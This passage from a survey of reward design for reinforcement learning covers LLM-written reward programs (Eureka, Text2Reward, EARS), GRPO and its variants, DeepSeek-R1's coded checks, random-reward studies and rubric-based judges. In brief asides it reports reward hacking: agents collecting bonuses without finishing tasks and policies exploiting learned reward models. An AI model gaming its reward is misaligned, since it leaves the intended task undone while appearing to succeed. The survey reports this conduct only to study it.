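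Eureka's search improved its results considerably. Two rounds of 16 programs beat 32 written in a single round, and giving GPT-4 only *F*, without the separate components, lowered the average score on the nine-task benchmark by 28.6%. On several tasks, starting the search from the expert's reward beat both that reward and Eureka's own. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

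Eureka picks the winning program by its score on *F*, which somebody had to code, and not by the task description. For 20 of the tasks, *F* only records whether the agent succeeded, which is far easier to write than a reward an agent can learn from. But *F* can leave out things people care about. In a separate experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and wrote comments to replace the automatic reflection. The resulting policy ran a bit slower than the one from Eureka's best reward, but a large majority of the 20 people who saw videos of both preferred it.

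### Watching the result

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) was designed to use human feedback. An expert describes the simulator as a set of Python classes, GPT-4 writes a reward program for the stated goal, and a user watches a video of the trained policy and says what is wrong with it. Even without this feedback, the generated programs did about as well as expert-written ones or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. The method taught Hopper to backflip from one instruction, where Christiano's team had needed 900 comparisons. The researchers judged the backflips from videos and counted all 100 trials as successes. When they asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, it lay the wrong way up because the instruction hadn't said which way up it should be. One sentence of feedback fixed the problem.

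By 2026, models could watch videos of trained policies and judge them. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid that would walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Eureka's method, rerun with GPT-5, produced a humanoid that threw the package. Throwing and pushing both count as delivery, so GPT-5 could not detect the fault from the numbers in the reflection. The team's system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks. GPT-5 watches videos of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the scores, and the system keeps the reward program with the highest average. RDA's humanoid pushed the package as asked. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA succeeded about as often as Eureka and got higher ratings for following the instruction. GPT-4.1 supplied those ratings, so they partly measure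 whether two OpenAI models interpret an instruction in the same way. Under RDA, code still scores every step of training, but GPT-5's scores replace *F* in choosing which code to keep.

In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) arranged candidate reward functions in a search tree so that the model could make better use of earlier attempts. They tested the method on 17 control tasks.

Reward code that a language model writes in a single attempt can be worse than no bonuses at all. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write bonuses for agents in small grid worlds. The most common faults were misreading the simulator's interface and what they call reward flooding, where the agent keeps collecting bonuses without finishing the task, as the bicycle agent did by circling. On a small map with lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without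 bonuses and 38.2% with Haiku's first attempt, though results varied widely between runs. On a larger map, where the agent must find a key and open a door, agents succeeded 97.6% of the time after up to three rounds of diagnosis and revision, compared with 2.3% without bonuses. But a fixed list of typical faults accounted for much of the gain. When the single-attempt prompt included the same list, revising showed no statistically significant benefit in any of six comparisons across three models and two tasks, after correction for multiple tests.

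### "The End of Reward Engineering"

Su and colleagues, writing about multi-agent learning, cite systems like Eureka to argue that designing rewards by hand is "approaching obsolescence". When several agents train together, a designer has to divide the credit for a shared success, and a reward that produces cooperation now may stop doing so once the other agents have changed.

They give three reasons for stating goals in language. First, words keep meaning that a weighted sum loses. For example, "collaborate efficiently" covers both smooth handovers and recovery from failure, and it applies to two robots as well as to twenty. Second, a language model can revise a reward soon after the agents start exploiting it, whereas an engineer may need days or weeks. Third, people can read and approve a sentence more easily than a list of weights.

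All the evidence Su and colleagues offer comes from other work, and most of it concerns single agents. They cite Eureka, Text2Reward and CARD, a system in which a language model judges whether the agent's behaviour matches the goal. They also cite DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained with verifiable rewards, but this example arguably counts against replacing hand-written rewards, because its rewards come from programs that check answers. They acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents are limited. They propose five experiments but report no results, and they expect engineers to keep refining model-drafted rewards in the near future. The paper makes a case for a research programme but doesn't establish that hand-written rewards are being replaced.

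In one proposed experiment, the designer announces partway through training that "safety is now paramount", and the target becomes 0.3 × speed + 0.7 × safety, but the announcement fits weights of 0.1 for speed and 0.9 for safety just as well.

### Testing the description alone

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, measured how well a model fills in such numbers. Gemini 3 wrote reward programs for three simulated problems: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. For each problem, the researchers treated two existing reward functions as the true aim and checked how closely Gemini's program agreed with them. Gemini had to work from the description, without training a policy and revising the program afterwards as Eureka does, because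 the researchers were interested in problems where trying out a bad reward is dangerous or expensive.

To measure agreement, they ranked 500 trajectories by the true reward and again by the generated one, then calculated Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A score of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. Without ties, a score of 0.2 means the two rewards agree on 60% of pairs, and 0.85 means they agree on 92.5%.

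Gemini received either no description of the aim, a realistic description like one a careful person might write, or a "privileged" description written by a model that had seen the true reward's code. For one of the pandemic rewards, the realistic description includes "Public health is the priority, but not at any cost". The privileged description gives a numerical tradeoff, in which another 1% of the population in critical condition is as bad as the strictest lockdown.

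For the insulin reward that aims to minimise health risks, Gemini's programs scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic description and 0.21 with the privileged one. These are averages of three runs, and the differences are well within the margin of error. For the pandemic reward with the exchange rate, the scores were 0.68 with the realistic description and 0.58 with the privileged one, which are also not clearly different.

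The insulin description suggests one reason the extra detail didn't help. It correctly gives a unit of glucose risk the same weight as a unit of insulin, but defines the risk only as a non-linear function that penalises readings outside the target range. In the true formula, the risk is lowest near 140 mg/dL, and a reading of 70 carries almost three times as much risk as a reading of 210. A model given only the description has to guess how much risk each reading carries, so knowing the relative weights is of limited use.

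### Finding the weights by comparison

EARS, a method from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, defines the reward as a weighted sum of features, $w^\top\phi$, and finds the features and weights separately, much as Mu and colleagues did for refusals. To find the features, EARS has one copy of Gemini play a stakeholder and another play a facilitator. They discuss what people might care about, keep what the simulator can measure, and write each feature as a Python function with a plausible range.

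EARS finds the weights by asking which of two imagined outcomes is better. An imagined outcome is only a list of totals, one for each feature, drawn at random from the ranges, so nobody has to run the simulator. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, which keeps each question to a single trade-off. Suppose the stakeholder would rather have another 0.5% of the population critically ill than a strict lockdown. One percentage point of critical illness must then weigh less than two lockdowns. If the stakeholder would accept the lockdown to prevent another 2%, a percentage point must weigh more than half a lockdown. In general, a preference for outcome A over outcome B adds the constraint

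$$w^\top(\Phi_A - \Phi_B) > 0$$

where Φ is an outcome's list of totals. EARS samples many possible pairs and asks about the one on which the weights still allowed disagree most. (If the answers are noisy, it fits the weights with the Bradley–Terry model.)

In one version, Gemini reads the description and answers the questions itself, so EARS and direct prompting start from the same text. These are the scores for four of the six true rewards:

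| True reward | Direct prompting, realistic | Direct prompting, privileged | EARS, realistic | EARS, privileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: lowest health risk | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: lowest cost | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic: illness, strictness and stability | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: average speed | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Both methods did badly on the other two rewards. On a traffic reward that balances speed, spacing and smooth driving, direct prompting scored 0.27 with the realistic description, which was better than EARS, and the two methods scored 0.17 and 0.20 with the privileged description. On a pandemic reward that also penalises tightening the rules when infections are low, EARS scored only 0.32 with the privileged description. It scored 0.73 when noisy answers simulated from the true reward replaced Gemini's, so Gemini's answers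 seem to have been a bigger obstacle than the features. The 0.73 may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers fitted the simulated answerer to the same trajectories they used for the evaluation.

Direct prompting got a perfect score when the true reward was average speed and the description was privileged. That reward has only one feature, so Gemini had no weights to set once the description named it. A description also helped a lot with the insulin reward based on cost, probably because few people would guess that the aim was to save money. In both cases, Gemini learned what to measure from the description. The comparisons made the largest difference for the insulin reward based on health risk, where Gemini could easily guess which features mattered but not how much each one mattered.

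The comparisons also depend on good features. When EARS drew its imagined outcomes from the simulator's raw variables, scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other, even with answers from the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't train policies on the finished rewards or have people make the comparisons. They leave open whether people could sensibly compare outcomes that may be physically impossible.

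## Group-based training and the return of coded checks, 2024 to 2025

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one and return a reward of 1 or 0, so nobody has to choose weights for different features of the answer. During 2024 and 2025, developers began training language models on rewards of this kind at a large scale. They also simplified the algorithm that uses rewards to update the model. The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made both changes famous, so people often treat them as one, but a developer can adopt either without the other.

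### Replacing the value network

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that PPO's value network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. The network must also predict the final reward at every token, which is difficult. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that a model that reasons at length often revises and contradicts its earlier steps, which makes predictions from a partial response even less reliable.

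PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how heavily it relies on these predictions. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is essentially the final reward minus the prediction made at that token. Lower values bring in more of the network's later predictions, which reduces noise but adds the network's errors. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tried several values while training on human preferences. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as they lowered λ. DeepSeek found much the same on competition mathematics, where PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common default of 0.95 and nearly as well at 1.

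Ahmadian and colleagues think the explanation is that a pre-trained language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. Its updates are therefore much less noisy than those of an agent that starts from random behaviour, and reducing the noise further isn't worth the added error. They dropped the value network and used an older method called leave-one-out. The policy writes *k* responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average score of the others:

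$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

For four summaries with scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, the baseline for the best one is the average of the other three, 6.67, so its advantage is 1.33. The worst gets −1.33, and the other two get 0. Because each response's own score is left out of its baseline, the baseline does not change the average direction of the update. Subtracting the plain average of all four scores instead gives −1, 0, 0 and +1. For *k* responses, the two versions differ only by a constant factor of *k*/(*k* − 1), so the choice matters little in practice.

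With learned reward models for the reward and GPT-4 as the evaluator, leave-one-out with four responses per prompt produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 77.9% of the time, compared with 67.6% for PPO and 66.6% for DPO. On a dialogue task with a Llama model, leave-one-out scored 64.1%, PPO 32.0% and DPO 61.9%. The PPO dialogue run had probably gone wrong in some way, because its score looks too low to be typical and its replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for leave-one-out. The smaller gap on summaries is therefore better evidence of how the two methods compare.

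### GRPO

DeepSeek published GRPO the same month, February 2024. For each question the policy writes a group of *G* responses, and each response's advantage is its distance from the group's mean, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the response gets this same advantage, which then goes into PPO's clipped objective:

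$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here |*y_i*| is the number of tokens in response *i*, and ρ is PPO's ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. GRPO keeps the KL penalty as a separate term, whereas PPO subtracts it from each token's reward. DeepSeek suspects that PPO's version discourages long responses, because the penalty adds up over their length. Lambert notes in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that GRPO-style training is close to leave-one-out, apart from the KL term and the clipping.

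Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using about 144,000 questions and 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). When they drew many answers to each question, the most common answer was right more often after training than before, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. They concluded that training had made the model more consistent at giving correct answers it could already produce.

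The reward in these experiments came from a reward model that the team had trained on labels from a rule that checked answers. GRPO removes the value network and accepts scores from any source. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a method that doesn't require an estimated reward model, which fits its best-known use but not its first.

### What the division does

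Suppose a coded check gives four answers to one question scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Suppose a judge instead scores the same answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are again +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the policy gets the same update. If all four scores are equal, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so developers add a small constant to the denominator, as in *AgentMath* (2025). Every advantage is then zero, and the question contributes nothing.

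Replacing every score *r* in a group with *ar* + *b*, where *a* is positive, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, and *a* and *b* can differ between prompts. A scorer therefore doesn't need to be calibrated across prompts. It can score poems too high and essays too low, or spread its scores more widely on one prompt than another, as long as the gaps between scores for the same prompt are in the right proportions. Any per-prompt baseline removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores, and GRPO also removes the scale.

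The same property magnifies small differences. Suppose four answers are equally good, but the judge scores them 7.01, 7.00, 7.00 and 7.01. The advantages are still +1, −1, −1 and +1, so these accidental differences move the policy as much as the differences between right and wrong answers would. Random differences only slow learning, but if the judge slightly prefers longer answers, training will favor length just as strongly as it would favor correctness when the answers are otherwise equal. A check that returns only 1 or 0 avoids this, because equally correct answers get exactly equal scores.

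Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation and also the division by each response's length. The first change has this effect on the advantages:

| Scores | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | +0.05, −0.05, −0.05, +0.05 |
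| 7.01, 7.00, 7.00, 7.01 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | +0.005, −0.005, −0.005, +0.005 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Under Dr. GRPO, the accidental difference of 0.01 has almost no effect. But the scorer's scale now matters. If a judge uses the full range of scores on some prompts and a narrow band on others, the prompts scored across the full range have much more influence on training.

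Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability *p* and the reward is 1 or 0, the update without the division follows the gradient of *p* on average. The standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so in a large group GRPO multiplies that gradient by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). A question that the policy gets right 2% of the time therefore weighs 3.6 times as much as one it gets right half the time. With groups of 16 the ratio is only about 1.9, because 72% of the groups for the harder question contain no correct answer and produce no update. Very easy questions get the same extra weight. Liu and colleagues call this a bias. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that the objective without the division is the average pass rate. A developer who cares most about rare successes might prefer the original weighting.

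Dividing by length is harder to defend, because it favours long wrong answers over short wrong ones and short right answers over long right ones. It spreads each response's advantage across its tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. In their tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO maintained accuracy and made wrong answers substantially shorter. The division apparently caused some of the growth in response length during training that many researchers had read as a sign that models were learning to reflect.

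The effect of these choices on accuracy is less clear. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several variants on a 1-billion-parameter model and grade-school problems. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and standard GRPO reached 52.6%. Dr. GRPO's average lead was smaller than the difference between its two runs. The policy's prompt mattered far more. One set-up more than doubled accuracy when the prompt included three worked examples, but hardly improved it when the prompt contained only the question.

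### Tülu 3 and verifiable rewards

In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave training on coded checks the name by which most researchers now know it, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The policy earns a reward only if a program verifies that its response is correct. They used it as the last of three training stages, after imitation of good responses and DPO. The prompts came from grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. These are the scores of their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, after each stage:

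| Benchmark | Imitation | DPO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |

DPO greatly raised the chat score but lowered the score on competition problems. Training with coded checks more than reversed that loss and improved the other two skills the checks covered by about a point each. Programming, which they didn't cover, slipped slightly. The gains were roughly limited to what the checks measured, and at this point the stage was a small final adjustment to a model that had learned most of its behaviour from examples and preferences.

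The word "verifiable" covers checks of very different strength. Running a program against hidden tests nearly establishes that it works. SWE-RL, described in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), uses GRPO with a rule that compares the policy's bug fix with the one programmers actually made. A correct fix written differently could get a low score, so this reward is more like ROUGE than like hidden tests. The resulting model nonetheless solved 41.0% of a standard set of real software problems, then the best result for a medium-sized model.

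### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek went further and made coded checks the main training signal. Its first model of this kind, R1-Zero, started from a pre-trained model and had no imitation stage. The prompt told it to reason and then answer, but not how to reason. The reward had two equally weighted parts.

The accuracy reward depended on the task. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the reference. Code had to pass a set of tests, and multiple-choice questions had a correct option. The format reward checked that the model placed its reasoning between two tags, but neither reward assessed the reasoning itself.

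DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training, a problem Gao and colleagues had measured with a simulated human. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, generating 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to re-examine its own reasoning.

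The checks limited what DeepSeek could train on. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also needed tests for thousands of programming problems from contest sites that don't publish them. DeepSeek prompted an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generate test inputs. It threw out tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that caught known faulty solutions. So a language model wrote part of the "coded" check, much as GPT-4 wrote reward programs for robots, but here DeepSeek could test the result against real solutions.

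R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. The reward depended only on the answer and the tags, so it gave the policy no reason to avoid this. For R1, the successor, DeepSeek first had the model imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It also added a third coded term to the reward:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of the reasoning}}$$

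This language-consistency reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can read. Engineers had long patched robot rewards in the same way.

Coded checks could not score creative writing, role-play or general advice, so DeepSeek also used two learned reward models to train R1. To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. It instructed V3 to write its own answer first, then consider whether each answer in the pair was helpful, relevant and concise. DeepSeek ran every comparison four times with the order of the answers randomised, kept only pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of winners and losers, which left 66,000 pairs. To train the safety model, it used 106,000 prompts with responses that annotators or models had labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.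 The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning too.

DeepSeek brought these learned rewards in only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The scores after each stage show what the different rewards contributed:

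| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (coded checks only) | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1: imitation of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1: coded checks | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1: imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1: coded checks and learned reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

When DeepSeek trained R1 on coded checks alone, the mathematics score rose by 15 points, from 59.0 to 74.0, but there was little benefit on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, two tests of chat in which a language model picks the better answer. The final stage raised both chat scores but did little for mathematics. Part of the ArenaHard gain should be discounted because DeepSeek had used that benchmark's prompt format to label the comparisons behind its helpfulness reward, so the policy was trained to satisfy something close to the test's judge prompt.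 The gain on AlpacaEval was even larger, however, so the shared prompt format can't fully explain the improvement in chat.

R1 used GRPO throughout, with coded checks for some prompts and learned reward models for others. The optimiser and the source of reward vary independently in other projects too:

| Training run | Optimiser | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | PPO | Learned reward model |
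| Ahmadian and colleagues | Leave-one-out | Learned reward model |
| Shao and colleagues | GRPO | Learned reward model |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, a replication of R1-Zero | PPO | Coded checks |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, reasoning tasks | GRPO | Coded checks |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, general tasks | GRPO | Learned reward models |

A judge can also fill the last column. GRPO suits a judge because the judge's scores are rarely comparable across prompts, but it also magnifies the noise in those scores.

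R1's success set off a growth in reinforcement learning. By Lambert's figures, R1's reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as its pre-training. For Beam, an open model from October 2026, the figure is more than 170%.

### The code around the check

Even a reward that only compares two answers can need design work. When a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce DeepSeek's result with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. *DAPO* (2025) describes what the team had to add.

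A program can't easily tell whether two formulas are equivalent, so the team had a language model rewrite each problem to have an integer answer. If the original answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, the new question asked for *a* + *b* + *c*. Adapting the task to the check is reasonable in mathematics but would be harder to justify for a summary.

Length needed more care. Training has to cut responses off somewhere, and the obvious rule gives an unfinished response the score for a wrong answer. This punishes sound reasoning merely for being long. The team first excluded such responses from the update, which raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. Later it added a graded penalty to the score of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With *L* as the number of tokens, the penalty is

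$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < L \le 20{,}480\\[6pt] -1 & L > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is much better than a wrong answer of any length gets. People chose both thresholds, as they do in any shaped reward. Adding the penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%.

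GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify small penalties from graded terms like this one. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct, but one runs 410 tokens over the first threshold and scores 0.9 while the others score 1. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the long answer an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among fifteen right ones would get. DAPO avoids this case by discarding every group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, and sampling more questions to replace them. DAPO added this step because groups with equal accuracy rewards contribute no gradient and waste part of each batch. The step brought the largest single gain, from 42% to 50%.

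The other two changes were to the optimiser. One gave every token in a group equal weight, so that long responses count in full, and raised the score by one point. The other raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. Under the usual limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round, while the limit for a token at 90% is 108%, which has no effect. Clipping therefore constrains unlikely tokens but not likely ones, and the team found that its policy had been settling into near-identical responses. The gain from each change depends on the order in which the team made them, so these figures are approximate. Still, about nine of the 20 points came from changes to the treatment of long answers, and none came from a better test of correctness.

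### Random rewards

To test whether training works because the check supplies information, Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues, including Lambert, replaced the check with scores unrelated to whether the answer was right in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checks, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo 2, improved little or got worse.

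GRPO turns random rewards into advantages of the usual size. But these advantages raise the probability of each response as often as they lower it, so the updates cancel on average before clipping. The model can't have learned any mathematics from the reward, so the gain must have come from the model itself, the algorithm or the test.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping. Clipping restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so random updates can push the policy towards whatever it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style resembling computer code. On this account, training made that useful habit more frequent, and a model without such a habit would gain nothing.

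*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. It suggests that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that Qwen couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Memorisation would explain why Qwen already had the knowledge, but not how random updates brought it out.

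Other researchers doubt both accounts. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found the effect of clipping too small to act as a training signal. That work also found that random rewards improved stronger models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's responses are, and argues that its own training data isn't contaminated. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so their disagreement is hard to resolve.

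The score before training can be as misleading as the score after it. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning and changed only the template, the standard text wrapped around each question. The model scored 50.6% with Qwen's own template, 69.0% with no template and 0% with DeepSeek's. Removing Qwen's template raised the score by 18.4 points, nearly as much as training on random rewards did. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also finds that a mismatched template probably made the untrained model look worse than it was. Some of the improvement attributed to learning to reason may therefore be recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

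*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives further evidence that the prompt matters. In one experiment, the researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The researchers suggest that the instruction can draw out relevant behaviour the model already has, and that some of the random updates then reinforce it.

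The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which was released after Qwen2.5-Math. A developer who reports that a new reward improved a Qwen model on an older benchmark should therefore also report the gain from random rewards.

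## Rubrics and judge prompts as rewards, 2025 to 2026

GRPO needs one number for each response in a group, and either a program or a judge can supply it. For much of what people ask a chatbot, such as medical advice or a draft contract, no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, so a judge is useful. Mu and colleagues had scored refusals by asking a judge narrow questions based on one written policy. In 2025, researchers began to use a separate rubric for every training prompt, because a good answer about kidney stones must cover different things than one about boric acid. A training set of 20,000 prompts then needs 20,000 rubrics, so language models often write them.

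### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in separate runs on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. They presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for medicine, and its o3-mini wrote those for science. For each rubric, the model received the question, a reference answer and instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had to be one sentence that a judge could apply without outside knowledge, and had to have a weight and one of four labels: Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake). The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

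One question describes a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose). The reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. In shortened form, the rubric reads:

| Label | Weight | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
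| Essential | 5 | Applies the correct formula |
| Essential | 5 | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours |
| Important | 4 | Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction |
| Important | 3 | Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq |
| Important | 3 | Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately |
| Optional | 2 | Says what the blood values indicate |
| Pitfall | −1 | Gives the full dose without mentioning the risks of overcorrection |

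During training, the policy wrote 16 responses to each question without seeing the rubric. GPT-4o-mini judged them in one of two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and a program calculates

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *c_j* is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. For this method, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numerical weights with one value per label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for avoiding a Pitfall. A coded check that compares an answer with the correct one is the special case of a single criterion with a weight of 1.

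In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the question, the response and the whole rubric with its labels, then gives one rating from 1 to 10. The judge, rather than a formula, determines how much each criterion affects the rating.

The two methods can score the same answer very differently. Suppose a response applies the formula correctly but recommends the full 780 mEq, a dangerous dose, with no warning. If the judge credits the calculation, explicit aggregation gives the response 2.7 out of 5.3 points, or about half. The instructions for writing rubrics say that missing an Essential criterion makes a response invalid, but a weighted average can't express that rule. A judge that reads the whole rubric could still give the response a 1.

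### Where the gains came from

Implicit aggregation gave the best results in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. They compared it with direct rating, in which the same judge scores a response from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and found relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench (5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians) and 7% on GPQA-Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions). Its lead over a judge that compared each response with the reference answer was much smaller. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than four general criteria, such as being concise and free of errors.

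The HealthBench result probably overstates the method's benefit, because training and evaluation both used rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPQA-Diamond is scored on whether the policy chooses the right option, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the policy improved.

A further experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, separates the rubric from the reference answer:

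| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score 7.8 points above direct rating. A rubric written without a reference answer raised it 8.1 points, and a rubric based on one raised it 12.0. The benefits of rubrics and reference answers evidently overlap, since a good rubric contains much of what is in the reference answer. Rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, also without reference answers, led to a score of 31.9%, so even a weak model can break a question into useful criteria.

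The rubrics also helped weak judges most. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% with direct rating. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were almost equal, at 25.0% and 24.9%.

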